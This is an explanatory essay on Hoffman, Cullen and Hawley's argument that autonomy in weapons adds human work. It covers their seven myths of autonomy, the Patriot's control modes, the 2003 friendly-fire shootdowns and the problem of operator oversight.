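# Hoffman, Cullen and Hawley on the Myths of Autonomous Weapons and the Need for Human Oversight

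## What did Hoffman, Cullen and Hawley argue, and which beliefs did they call myths?

Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon can select targets and fire on them without anyone approving each shot. A few weapons of roughly this kind have existed for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles, and since 2013 diplomats at the United Nations have discussed whether the world needs new rules for them. In 2016 Robert Hoffman, Timothy Cullen and John Hawley published "The Myths and Costs of Autonomous Weapon Systems" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a journal about nuclear weapons and other dangers from technology. They approached the subject through human factors, the study of how people perform with machines and how to design machines, training and jobs accordingly. They argued that autonomy changes and adds to the human work a weapon requires.

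Hoffman and Hawley made related arguments in other papers. In 2013, Hoffman and three colleagues published a list of seven myths about autonomous systems. Hawley wrote a report on the Patriot missile system in 2017, and in 2018 he and Hoffman wrote a paper with two other colleagues for the people who buy weapons. The detailed claims below come from those papers, not the 2016 article.

### The authors and the debate they joined

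Hoffman worked at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Pensacola, where he studied expertise and how skilled people and machines work together. Cullen was an Air Force fighter pilot who wrote his doctoral thesis at MIT on the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone that the United States flew over Iraq and Afghanistan. Nobody sits in the Reaper, but Cullen (2011) observed its crews at work and described how people in different places pass along and rework information until they have found and killed a target. He traced what he saw to policy assumptions, professional identities and the tools themselves.

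Hawley was an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he looked back on more than 35 years with the Patriot, the Army's air and missile defence system. He had served as an air defence officer in the early 1970s and took part in studies of the Patriot before the Army fielded it in 1984. In 1992 he wrote a paper urging caution with its automatic mode. After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the Army asked his laboratory to find out why.

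By 2016 the public debate was mostly about a ban. In July 2015 more than 1,000 scientists and technologists, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, released an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Common Dreams (2015) reported that they warned of a "virtually inevitable" arms race and thought autonomous weapons feasible within "years, not decades". Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* describes the proposed ban as limited to offensive weapons that could target and fire without meaningful human control, so it presumably would not have covered a defensive system like the Patriot.

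The diplomats met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. They had held three informal meetings of experts by the time Sauer (2016) published *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*. Roff and Moyes (2016) traced the demand for human control to two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for delegates to the April 2016 meeting. The first is that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer has prompted it, without really understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The second premise is close to the concerns of human-factors researchers, who study what a person at a console can understand.

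The Pentagon wanted more autonomy. Its outside advisers on the Defense Science Board had urged it to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", as quoted in FAS's *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012). The study group was to assess effects on training and force structure, with a focus on cutting weapon costs and the number of personnel sent forward, according to the co-chairs' slides (Murphy and Shields, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, 2012). The Board began a second study in 2014 and released it in 2016. Its task was to help the military make greater operational use of autonomy, according to Zenko's *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems*, and it found perils as well as benefits. Llorens's *Defense Science Board Summer Study on Autonomy* lists fewer soldiers in harm's way and faster decisions among the benefits. Official thinking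 therefore included hopes of reducing personnel and protecting soldiers when Hoffman, Cullen and Hawley questioned such hopes.

### Modes of control, with the Patriot as example

Hawley places control of a weapon on a continuum from manual operation to full autonomy. The Patriot's two operating modes fall on either side of the most important boundary on that continuum.

| Mode of control | What people do | In the Patriot |
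|---|---|---|
| Manual | Carry out most or all of the task | Neither mode |
| In the loop | Keep selected key functions and make all or most decisions | Semi-automatic mode: no launch unless an operator authorises it |
| Supervisory, or on the loop | Set goals, monitor, and intervene when needed while the system runs the operation | Automatic mode: the system fires unless an operator halts the engagement |
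| Autonomous | Nothing: they can neither guide the system nor intervene | Neither mode |

In both the semi-automatic and automatic Patriot modes, the radar detects an object and the software classifies it before the crew brings in outside information. An operator can also abort a missile in flight in either mode. But if the crew does nothing, the missile launches in automatic mode and stays in the launcher in semi-automatic mode.

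Hawley also uses the term "near-autonomous" for the upper end of supervisory control, where people watch loosely but can still overrule a critical step such as the decision to engage. He puts the Patriot's automatic mode there. His main complaint is that it is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode" that gives the crew few chances to influence an engagement as it unfolds. The operator is nominally a supervisor but in practice can do little more than stop the engagement.

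### The seven myths of 2013

*The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), gives the fullest account of the mistaken beliefs. The paper was prompted by the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), which had urged the Pentagon to use autonomy more aggressively. They did not write to rebut that study, and on several of the myths they quote the Board at length and agree with it, so they were criticizing designers and sponsors more than the Pentagon's advisers.

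In paraphrase, the seven myths are:

1. Autonomy is a single thing that varies along one dimension.
2. "Levels of autonomy" provide a scientific basis for planning how to develop autonomous systems.
3. Autonomy is a widget, a component that an engineer can add to a machine.
4. Autonomous systems are autonomous.
5. Full autonomy, once engineers achieve it, removes the need for people and machines to collaborate.
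6. As machines gain autonomy, they simply substitute for human ability or multiply it.
7. Full autonomy is possible, and is always desirable.

The first four myths concern what the word "autonomy" means. They matter because a buyer who misunderstands autonomy will also misunderstand what it costs. The last three concern what happens to human work when machines take over tasks.

Bradshaw and colleagues reject the one-dimensional view of autonomy. They distinguish self-sufficiency, a machine's capability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. Giving much freedom to a machine with little competence is over-trust. Under-reliance is the opposite mismatch, and their example is NASA's early Mars rovers. The agency feared the high cost of a failure, so a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged vehicles that could have done more by themselves. A machine low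 in both qualities is a burden on its operators.

They argue that problems remain even when a machine has both high competence and high freedom, because the people around it often find it hard to follow. David Woods, one of the four authors, calls this "strong silent automation", meaning that the machine gives its operators too few signals to understand what it is doing or predict what it will do next. A designer therefore has to raise competence and freedom together while also keeping the machine's behaviour easy to follow.

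The scheme fits the Patriot well. Hawley reports an example of over-trust: before 2003, the Army held that crews should trust the system without question. He also describes the opposite error, in which operators restrict the system too tightly and can be overwhelmed when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, so the defence fails. Either mismatch can therefore occur with the same battery, depending on what is in the sky, and no fixed setting of the switch avoids both.

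The criticism of "levels of autonomy" follows from this. Engineers had long used ranked scales, most notably one derived from Thomas Sheridan's work in the 1970s, to describe how much of a task a computer performs. Some planners turned these levels into a roadmap of increasingly difficult milestones. The Board called that use "unproductive" and recommended that the Pentagon stop debating how to define the levels. In the passage that Bradshaw and colleagues reproduce, the Board reasoned that a mission consists of many functions, which change as it goes on and often run at the same time. People may handle one function while the computer handles another, and this division can shift from minute to minute, so a single number for the whole vehicle cannot describe it.

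Bradshaw and colleagues add seven objections of their own, of uneven quality. The best is that the levels do not form a consistent order, because a capability can be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness in the same situation, which leaves it with no obvious level. They also make the good point that a scale that only divides up tasks leaves out how team members support each other. Their complaint that levels give software designers too little guidance is weaker, because many useful concepts give designers no guidance.

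This partly conflicts with Hawley, whose continuum from manual control to full autonomy looks a lot like a scale of levels. The two can be reconciled if the continuum applies to one function at a time. "Semi-automatic" and "automatic" describe who controls the decision to fire, not classification, which the Patriot's software performs in both modes. Read that way, Hawley's terms are safe to use, and the error is treating the mode of one function as a measure of the whole weapon.

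The "widget" myth concerns procurement as well as philosophy. The Board complained that competing definitions had confused developers, acquisition officers, operators and commanders, and had wasted time and money, because they tended to present autonomy as a discrete component. Bradshaw and colleagues go further and treat autonomy as an idealised description of how machine, work and situation interact, rather than as a property of the machine. Hawley's more concrete version is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in effect, a fully automated system. On this view, two batteries with identical hardware and settings can differ in how autonomous they are because only one crew is able to question a classification. If he is right, an inspector cannot establish the degree of human control by examining the equipment alone.

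### Are autonomous systems autonomous?

The fourth myth is the most provocative, and Bradshaw and colleagues should have argued against it more carefully. They call the term "autonomous system" a misnomer because no machine or person can perform competently in every task and situation. A thermostat seems autonomous in a house but would do badly as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. A Navy SEAL seems independent but depends on a team, which depends on the wider Navy. The Board had made much the same point, writing that there are "no fully autonomous soldiers, sailors, airmen, or Marines" and that people supervise all machines to some degree.

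The conclusion follows if "autonomous" means able to do without people altogether, but hardly anyone who writes rules for weapons uses the word that way. The Pentagon's definition, which Husby, in *Offensive Autonomous Weapons*, calls the most commonly cited one, covers any weapon that can select and engage targets without further human intervention after activation, and it expressly includes weapons that a human supervises and can override. By that definition, a Patriot in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon system, and so are the close-in guns that Horowitz (2016) gives as examples of human-supervised autonomy already in service. Their dependence on crews doesn't exclude them, because the definition allows for crews.

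*A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* documents other definitions that draw the line elsewhere. The Netherlands reserved the term for weapons whose attacks people cannot stop once launched, which would seem to exclude a Patriot missile that an operator can abort. Norway distinguished "fully autonomous" weapons from highly automatic ones that already operate within tight limits of space and time. Hawley's definition of autonomy excludes any human ability to intervene, which is why he calls the Patriot near-autonomous. The same Patriot battery can therefore count as autonomous under the US definition but not under the Dutch one.

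So the slogan is wrong as a claim about whether autonomous weapons exist, and it is no reason to think a treaty would have nothing to regulate. It still holds as a claim about competence. A machine performs well within the conditions its designers assumed, but we can't tell from the label "autonomous" how wide those conditions are or what happens at their edge. Bradshaw and colleagues warn that software may perform very well by itself under these conditions and then "fail miserably" when the context changes. Better technology widens the range of conditions and may make failures at the edge rare, but a crew that rarely sees failures still has to deal with them when they happen.

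The Patriot's history supports this narrower claim. By Hawley's account, a systems engineer at the prime contractor told him that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic-missile system that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where the tolerance for risk was very high, and Hawley thinks near-autonomous control was a reasonable choice there. The Patriot works lower down, in a cluttered sky where misidentification is considerably more likely. Early studies in which Hawley took part indicated that the control logic was no longer adequate in this setting, because its algorithms were too "brittle" to handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably when used against ordinary aircraft. This is a single case, reported by a man with a long-standing view of the matter, but it is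 what one would expect if the 2013 argument is right.

### Between the ban and its opponents

This position resembles the case against autonomous weapons but is distinct from it. Advocates of a ban, such as Human Rights Watch in *Making the Case* (2016), object to weapons that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control over individual attacks. Their opponents answer that machines could fight more humanely than people. *Stephen Hawking Doesn't Have to Fear Killer Robots* (2015), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that machines do not suffer from fatigue or combat stress. The *Bulletin* had hosted a debate between the two camps, which Lasrick's *Debating a Ban On Autonomous Weapons* describes as covering whether such weapons would make civilians safer and whether an outright ban was the proper response.

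Hoffman's and Hawley's papers are almost entirely about the crew, which neither question mentions, and they cause difficulties for both camps. People who argue that autonomous weapons would be more humane compare a tireless machine with a tired soldier. The realistic comparison is between two work systems, each with its own machines, training, chain of command and crews, and both include tired people. People who argue for meaningful human control assume that humans can exercise it if the rules require it, an assumption a human-factors researcher would want to test. Hawley himself is "not opposed" to highly automated air defences, and thinks some situations, such as a mass missile attack, clearly require them. His conditions concern how an army develops the system, trains its crews and decides how far to trust it. Someone could accept everything he says about the Patriot and still favour a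 ban on moral or legal grounds, or oppose one.

In 2018 Hoffman and Hawley returned to the *Bulletin* with two co-authors, writing for a more practical audience. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) lists three beliefs familiar from weapons sales pitches: that automation reduces the need for manpower, that operators need less training, and that there will be fewer errors. Hoffman and his colleagues reply that operators must also monitor the technology and coordinate with it, that they need training to high proficiency, and that even well-intentioned systems cause new and unanticipated problems. They also criticise enthusiasts who expect computers to match and surpass human-like reasoning. That criticism is much weaker now that AI systems outdo most people on many reasoning tasks, but their replies to the three beliefs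 do not depend on it.

The 2018 version is much easier to prove wrong than the 2013 list because it concerns manpower, training and error rates, which an army can measure before and after it automates a weapon. The 2013 list included the question of whether autonomy has one dimension or two, which is a conceptual matter that a programme manager can ignore.

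## What happened when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. These two fratricides (the military's term for attacks on one's own side or allies) are the main example Hoffman and Hawley use to support their claim that automation brings new kinds of error. Hawley traces both shootdowns to an operating mode that the Army had at first told its crews not to use.

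### How automatic mode became normal

The Patriot inherited its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for defending against nuclear missiles. Once someone gave permission to begin, Hawley writes, "the computer fought the air battle". The mode was poorly suited to the more crowded sky in which the Patriot would operate, but by Hawley's account the Army kept it because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergency. Some officers wanted to use it as the normal way to fight, but when the first batteries entered service in 1984, the official guidance was to leave it off.

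From 1988 the Army upgraded the Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a crew to control each step. In 1991, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraq's Scud missiles. Hawley thinks the Army came out of that war "very full of itself regarding Patriot" and began to trust the automatic mode more than it should have. The Patriot's record didn't justify that confidence, since Congress's auditors later credited it with at most four intercepts of 47 Scuds, according to NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a repost of a 2004 news story.

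Hawley understates the Patriot's problems in 1991. He mentions anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft but adds that "nothing out of the ordinary actually occurred". The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* lists 20 false targets in the first week of the air war. Batteries fired 22 or 24 missiles at them, depending on the report. Stray signals from radar planes, jamming equipment and airport radars had entered through the back of the Patriot's radar, and flawed software turned them into missile tracks. Soldiers had no part in the decision to fire. Engineers changed the software and improvised shrouds for the radars, and units switched to a manual mode in which operators decided when to shoot.

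Before 2003, the Army had seen interference produce false missile tracks and the automatic mode fire at them. It had also returned the firing decision to human operators during a war. The history from 1991 to 2003 was less straightforward than Hawley suggests, and he does not explain why the manual procedure lapsed.

In 1992, while working on a command-and-control project for the air defence school at Fort Bliss, Texas, Hawley urged the people developing the system and its training to be cautious with automatic mode, but he did not persuade them. He set out his case in an unpublished paper, "The Human Side of Automation", which applied existing research on people and automation to air defence. After the shootdowns he gave it to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry, and a senior warrant officer on the investigating team told him that it "predicted everything that happened to Patriot"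 in Iraq.

Hawley, who received this praise, is our only source for it. A paper based on general research could predict that crews would trust the machine too much, but hardly that a particular transponder would fail. Still, Hawley deserves some credit for his written warning 11 years before the shootdowns.

### The Tornado

The fullest public account of the first shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF board of inquiry. Shortly before three in the morning local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. Their equipment sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which a friendly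 aircraft's transponder answers automatically, and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, and the rules of engagement let the crew fire in self-defence. They fired a missile, which killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The ground crew had tested the transponder before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. If it had responded to the encrypted query, the Patriot would not have classified the aircraft as a missile.

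The battery's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and it lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, which here means that the battery was working on its own, not that the machine was acting without its crew. The crew lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF query that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though a transponder without power might not have answered that query either.

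The board found that the Patriot's software classified the landing aircraft as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria were very broad, covering the many types available worldwide. The aircraft's silent transponder doesn't explain that error. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also criticised the planning of air routes, which had ignored the positions of Patriot batteries, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

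The British board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, which is long enough to hesitate. It thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training covered generic threats, not false alarms. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than 10 seconds, though he may be counting from a later moment. The one-minute figure is probably the better one because the board had witness statements from both countries.

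This makes the Tornado an awkward example of the dangers of automatic mode, because the board describes a crew who decided to launch after making the one check available to them. The crew were formally in control, and they approved the computer's mistake. Roff and Moyes worried about a similar case, in which a person presses a button because a computer has prompted them to.

The US and British governments explained the loss differently on the same day in May 2004. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence, and attributed the misidentification to the British aircraft's transponder. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the loss had no single cause, and listed the Patriot's classification criteria and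 rules of engagement as factors along with the transponder. The British explanation is better because it covers both the computer's error and the failure of the safeguard that should have caught it.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before a battery fired. According to Hawley, they had units put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. The computer could keep classifying tracks, but it couldn't fire a missile until someone returned a launcher to ready.

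On 2 April two F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to its command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. Central Command's investigators found that these reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the threat was real, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

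The tactical director at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or forgot in the rush, so the first available launcher fired. Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the F/A-18s, was killed. Under the standby procedure, an order to ready the launchers also authorised them to fire.

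Official accounts leave some doubt about whether the director meant to fire. The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which would mean there was no misunderstanding. According to the inquiry, as reproduced by NBC News Clone, the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", two missiles went up, and soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining that status. This wording is closer to Hawley's version. But Central Command also wrote that the staff had to launch an interceptor quickly, which suggests that they meant to fire.

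It is also unclear what the radar was following. Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw (2014), in *Myths of Automation, Part 2*, write that the F/A-18 "was misclassified as a tactical ballistic missile". In 2017 Hawley wrote instead that radar interference had produced a false missile track where there was nothing. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for a ballistic missile that did not exist, and found the F/A-18.

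How to prevent such an error depends on which kind it was. A working IFF reply could have corrected the computer if it had misidentified a real aircraft. But if the computer was tracking a false target, there was no transponder to reply, and the lack of a reply would have seemed to confirm the threat.

In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol, a physicist by training who taught security studies at MIT, suggests a mechanism that would reconcile the two versions. He argues that when two similar radars in the same operating mode track one aircraft, they can generate a false ballistic-missile target. The false track would then have come from a real aircraft, perhaps the F/A-18 itself. Postol presents this as a guess. If he is right, the second battery's crew did not confirm the missile independently, because their own radar may have helped create the false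 track.

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot batteries, then withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. The batteries launched no more missiles in that campaign.

### Two out of eleven

Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, of which nine were successful against ballistic missiles and two (18%) were fratricides. A Defense Science Board task force (2005) called eight of the nine successes and the other a probable success. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%. In the third, a US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to him. That was a dangerous failure, but the Patriot did not fire, so two out of 11 is the better figure for wrongful engagements.

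Eleven engagements is a very small sample. The exact 95% confidence interval for two out of 11 runs from about 2% to 52%, and even that assumes the engagements were independent, which is doubtful when crews shared the same software and training. There is also no comparison group, so we cannot use the figure to judge whether a less automated Patriot would have done better, or how many Iraqi missiles it would have missed.

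The 18% figure is the share of Patriot engagements that hit friendly aircraft, which is easy to confuse with the risk to each friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties and two were shot down, so the risk was about one loss per 20,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board puts the ratio of friendly sorties to enemy missiles at roughly 4,000 to 1. When there are so many friendly aircraft and so few enemy missiles, even very rare errors make up a large share of engagements. With half as many errors, one engagement in ten would still have hit a friendly aircraft.

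The task force called the Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success", and none of the nine missiles damaged coalition forces. But it thought the largely automatic way of operating, which would be needed against heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for this war, and it recommended more operator involvement and control. It also wanted to fix two faults that did not lie with the crew: the encrypted IFF system, whose poor performance in exercises was already well known, and the limited sharing of data between air defence systems, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone".

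### The Army Research Laboratory's assessment

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory for a human-factors assessment. He worried about a "lack of vigilance" among Patriot crews and their "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading documents from the inquiries, interviewing people around Fort Bliss, and observing Patriot training and operations. They briefed Vane in October.

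Vane wanted to know how his branch had reached the point where the two incidents were almost inevitable, rather than have them reconstructed again. The team therefore drew up what Hawley calls a logic model, a diagram of causes that was "explanatory in a broad, conceptual manner". This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses in an organisation, but it can't show how much each one contributed, or whether removing one of them would have saved either aircraft.

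In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley describes the assessment's two themes. The first, undisciplined automation, means automating functions without properly considering the effects on the people who must supervise them. Designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators, but for the Patriot, hardly anyone had worked out what the rest was or whether a crew could do it. The second theme, automation misuse, is that crews relied on the system too much. The team thought this misuse followed largely from earlier decisions by designers, trainers and commanders, and avoided putting too much blame on the crews.

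The most damaging finding is that the Army already knew the Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Operational tests going back to the 1980s had shown this, according to Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw. Developers did not fix the problem satisfactorily, and information about it did not reach operator training or unit procedures. Yet the Army assumed that crews would make up for the computer's errors, an assumption that Hawley notes it never tested. The Patriot mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which was a known risk according to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official quoted by Ding.

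The official inquiries support much of this. The RAF board criticised the same habit of trusting the system. The Defense Science Board finished its work in June 2004, four months before Hawley's briefing, so it did not take its conclusions from him. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the investigators shared evidence and Hawley's team read the Army board's reports.

### The tactical director, the Army and the contractor

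The Army's board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case, for failing to abort the engagement after launch despite having what the board judged to be enough evidence to do so. Hawley thinks the reprimand was unwarranted and calls the board's reasoning "an obvious example of hindsight bias", the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was.

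The timing supports Hawley. White's father said the missiles destroyed the aircraft in less than 10 seconds, according to NBC News Clone. In that time the director would have had to notice an unintended launch, reject a track that two batteries had confirmed, and order an abort. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

Hawley's view that the shootdowns were "incidents waiting to happen" could also be criticised as hindsight, and his 1992 paper is his best defence against that charge. He also disagrees with the board less than he appears to, because he borrows its criticisms of the Army's "blind faith in technology" and reliance on rote drills. The training could have been bad and one officer could still have made a mistake, but the worse the training was, the harder it is to justify punishing the officer.

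Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, looks further back, to how the Pentagon buys software. Raytheon, the Patriot's main contractor, developed the system by a "waterfall" process, which sets the requirements first and has soldiers try the product only near the end, when changing the basic design is too expensive. Ding's clearest example is from 1991, when a Patriot failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Patriot's software lost precision when its computer ran for long periods without a restart. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect operators to run the computer for that long.

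Ding's theory fits well with Hawley's account, partly because Hawley is one of Ding's main sources. Like Ding, Hawley complains of an "irreversible waterfall" in military procurement, and undisciplined automation is the kind of design failure that Ding's theory predicts.

Hawley and Ding disagree about training. Hawley's team made greater expertise one of its two main recommendations, but Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have reduced the risk substantially, because they would have had so little time and information to overrule the computer. The details of both shootdowns count against Ding's view. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, and the Ministry of Defence summary indicates that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. If Hawley is right about the F/A-18, the director needed only to know which mode the batteries were in.

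Ding's case for correcting faults at the source is stronger. Tighter missile criteria would probably have protected the Tornado whoever was at the console, and no army can count on always having an expert in that seat. It's less clear that a different development process would have produced those criteria, since somebody would still have had to adjust them for Iraq.

He concedes too much about the F/A-18. He accepts that false tracks from neighbouring radars would have been hard to discover during development, and that the incident therefore fits the rival theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems fail through interactions nobody could have foreseen. The exact interaction may have been new in 2003, but Patriots had fired more than 20 missiles at nonexistent targets in 1991, so the Army and Raytheon had had 12 years' notice that stray signals could look like an incoming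 missile to a Patriot crew.

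## Why would more autonomy mean more human work, and what does it cost?

After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army cut the training of its Patriot crews and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. According to *Myths of Automation, Part 2*, one officer later explained to the Army Research Laboratory that the Army had mistakenly thought automation made well-trained crews unnecessary. The mistake is a natural one, since a machine that does more of the job would seem to need fewer and less knowledgeable people beside it. The last three of the seven myths of 2013 are versions of this belief.

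### Can a machine simply take a person's place?

The fifth myth is that full autonomy ends the need for people and machines to collaborate. Bradshaw and colleagues trace it to early research on machines that had to work alone. NASA designed its Remote Agent software for distant spacecraft, where instructions from Earth would arrive too late in an emergency. Autonomy made sense there, but researchers then pursued it for machines that work among people. One of the main stated reasons was to save on salaries. The US Navy, for example, started a programme because it believed more autonomous machinery would let it run large ships with smaller crews.

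Bradshaw and colleagues compare such a machine to a colleague who does every task well alone but cannot coordinate with anyone else. They add that military drones, NASA's rovers, underwater vehicles and disaster robots all depended on expert operators. That was true in 2013, but it describes only the machines of that time. They also say that the operators' involvement was, "or should have been", an intrinsic part of the mission. This claim is nearly impossible to refute, because if a later drone did well without its crew, they could still say the crew should have been there.

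The Tornado case is a better argument for their view. Even a much improved Patriot would operate among friendly aircraft, and other people change those aircraft's routes and identification codes from day to day. However well the system classifies what it detects, somebody has to make sure that the battery gets the changes.

The sixth myth is that machines substitute for human ability or multiply it. For decades, researchers tried to list what people and machines each do well and divide up the tasks accordingly. But people and machines share many functions, so automating part of a job makes them depend on each other in new ways. Researchers call the failure to see this the "substitution myth". A household robot may do the chores by itself, but its owner now has to set its goals, watch its progress and correct it. Bradshaw and colleagues conclude that more autonomy requires "different kinds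 of human expertise and not always fewer humans". They don't rule out cases in which automation does reduce the number of people.

The case against the seventh myth, that full autonomy is possible and always desirable, is the thinnest. It consists mostly of a table that sets the supposed benefits of automation against experience, adapted from a 1997 handbook chapter by Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings. Four of its eight rows bear directly on weapon crews:

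| Promised benefit | Complication in practice |
|---|---|
| The machine takes work off people's hands | People get new mental work, often at the wrong moment, and their superiors use each advance to demand more |
| People can concentrate on the right answer | They have more to keep track of and find it harder to stay aware of everything going on |
| People need less knowledge | They need new knowledge and skills, and may lack the context to make decisions |
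| People make fewer errors | New errors arise when people and machines fail to coordinate, and the machine may hide information that people need |

Bradshaw and colleagues call these complications "empirical results", but the table contains no numbers, so a buyer cannot use it to judge whether a complication outweighs the benefit beside it. It works best as a list of things to check. They grant that minimising human involvement can make sense, for example in some manufacturing jobs.

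### How the operator's job changes

In air defence, Hawley says, these complications begin when routine work moves to the machine. The operator's job changes from controlling the system to monitoring it. The operator has less to do from moment to moment, but an automated system tends to have more components, each with indicators that someone has to watch.

Monitoring is hard mental work, and people do it badly when nothing happens for hours. Major General Vane, who asked for the Patriot assessment, described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect anyone in this position to stay vigilant for that long.

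After a long run without seeing the system fail, operators come to believe that it doesn't, and they skip checks they would otherwise make. They also lose track of what the system is doing, so when something abnormal happens, they notice it later and take longer to regain control. Over months and years they can lose basic skills too, which Hawley says has become a significant problem among airline and other pilots who rely too much on automated flight controls.

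Computers handle the ordinary situations, so the operator has to take over in the hardest, most unusual cases, with little time and little recent practice. Simulators are of limited help because extreme situations are difficult to reproduce in training.

Hawley calls this the "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and full, reliable automation. This limits his argument, because if the danger lies in the middle, an army could escape it either by returning to manual control or by using a sufficiently reliable machine. He judged in 2017 that the technology was "not yet that good". His case against near-autonomous weapons therefore depends on how often the machine fails, which someone has to measure for each new system.

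An army may be able to reduce misplaced trust more easily than boredom, which comes with the job. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment on automation bias, the unwarranted reliance on what an automated system recommends. It compared people at the US Military Academy, which trains Army officers, with the general public. The military group had better calibrated views of AI and was less prone to automation bias. The study presents this as the first direct experimental evidence on the bias in a military population, and concludes that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce it.

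This is good news for armies, but according to the study, standard procedures can still require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Senior commanders are then at fault, and a soldier's own resistance to automation bias is little help. The Army had given Patriot crews such instructions before 2003, so the finding need not contradict the Patriot story. The experiment is also little evidence about vigilance, since weighing a computer's advice is a different task from watching a quiet radar screen all night.

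### Why vetoing the computer can look like a mistake

Even an alert and sceptical operator faces a statistical problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a computer makes 10,000 classifications and gets 10 wrong. The operator vetoes 60% of the wrong ones, a respectable rate, and 1% of the right ones.

| | Computer wrong (10) | Computer right (9,990) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator vetoes | 6 | About 100 |
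| Operator accepts | 4 | About 9,890 |

The operator stops six of the computer's errors and misses four, but also rejects about 100 correct classifications, so only about one in 18 vetoes is justified. Adding the operator raises the total number of mistakes from 10 to about 104. A commander who graded crews by their share of correct decisions would give the highest grade to an operator who never intervened.

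That would be a poor way to grade them, because some mistakes do more harm than others. This operator makes about 17 needless vetoes for each error stopped. That is worthwhile if a veto means spending ten more seconds checking an aircraft and the alternative is shooting down a friendly crew, but probably not if a veto lets a ballistic missile through.

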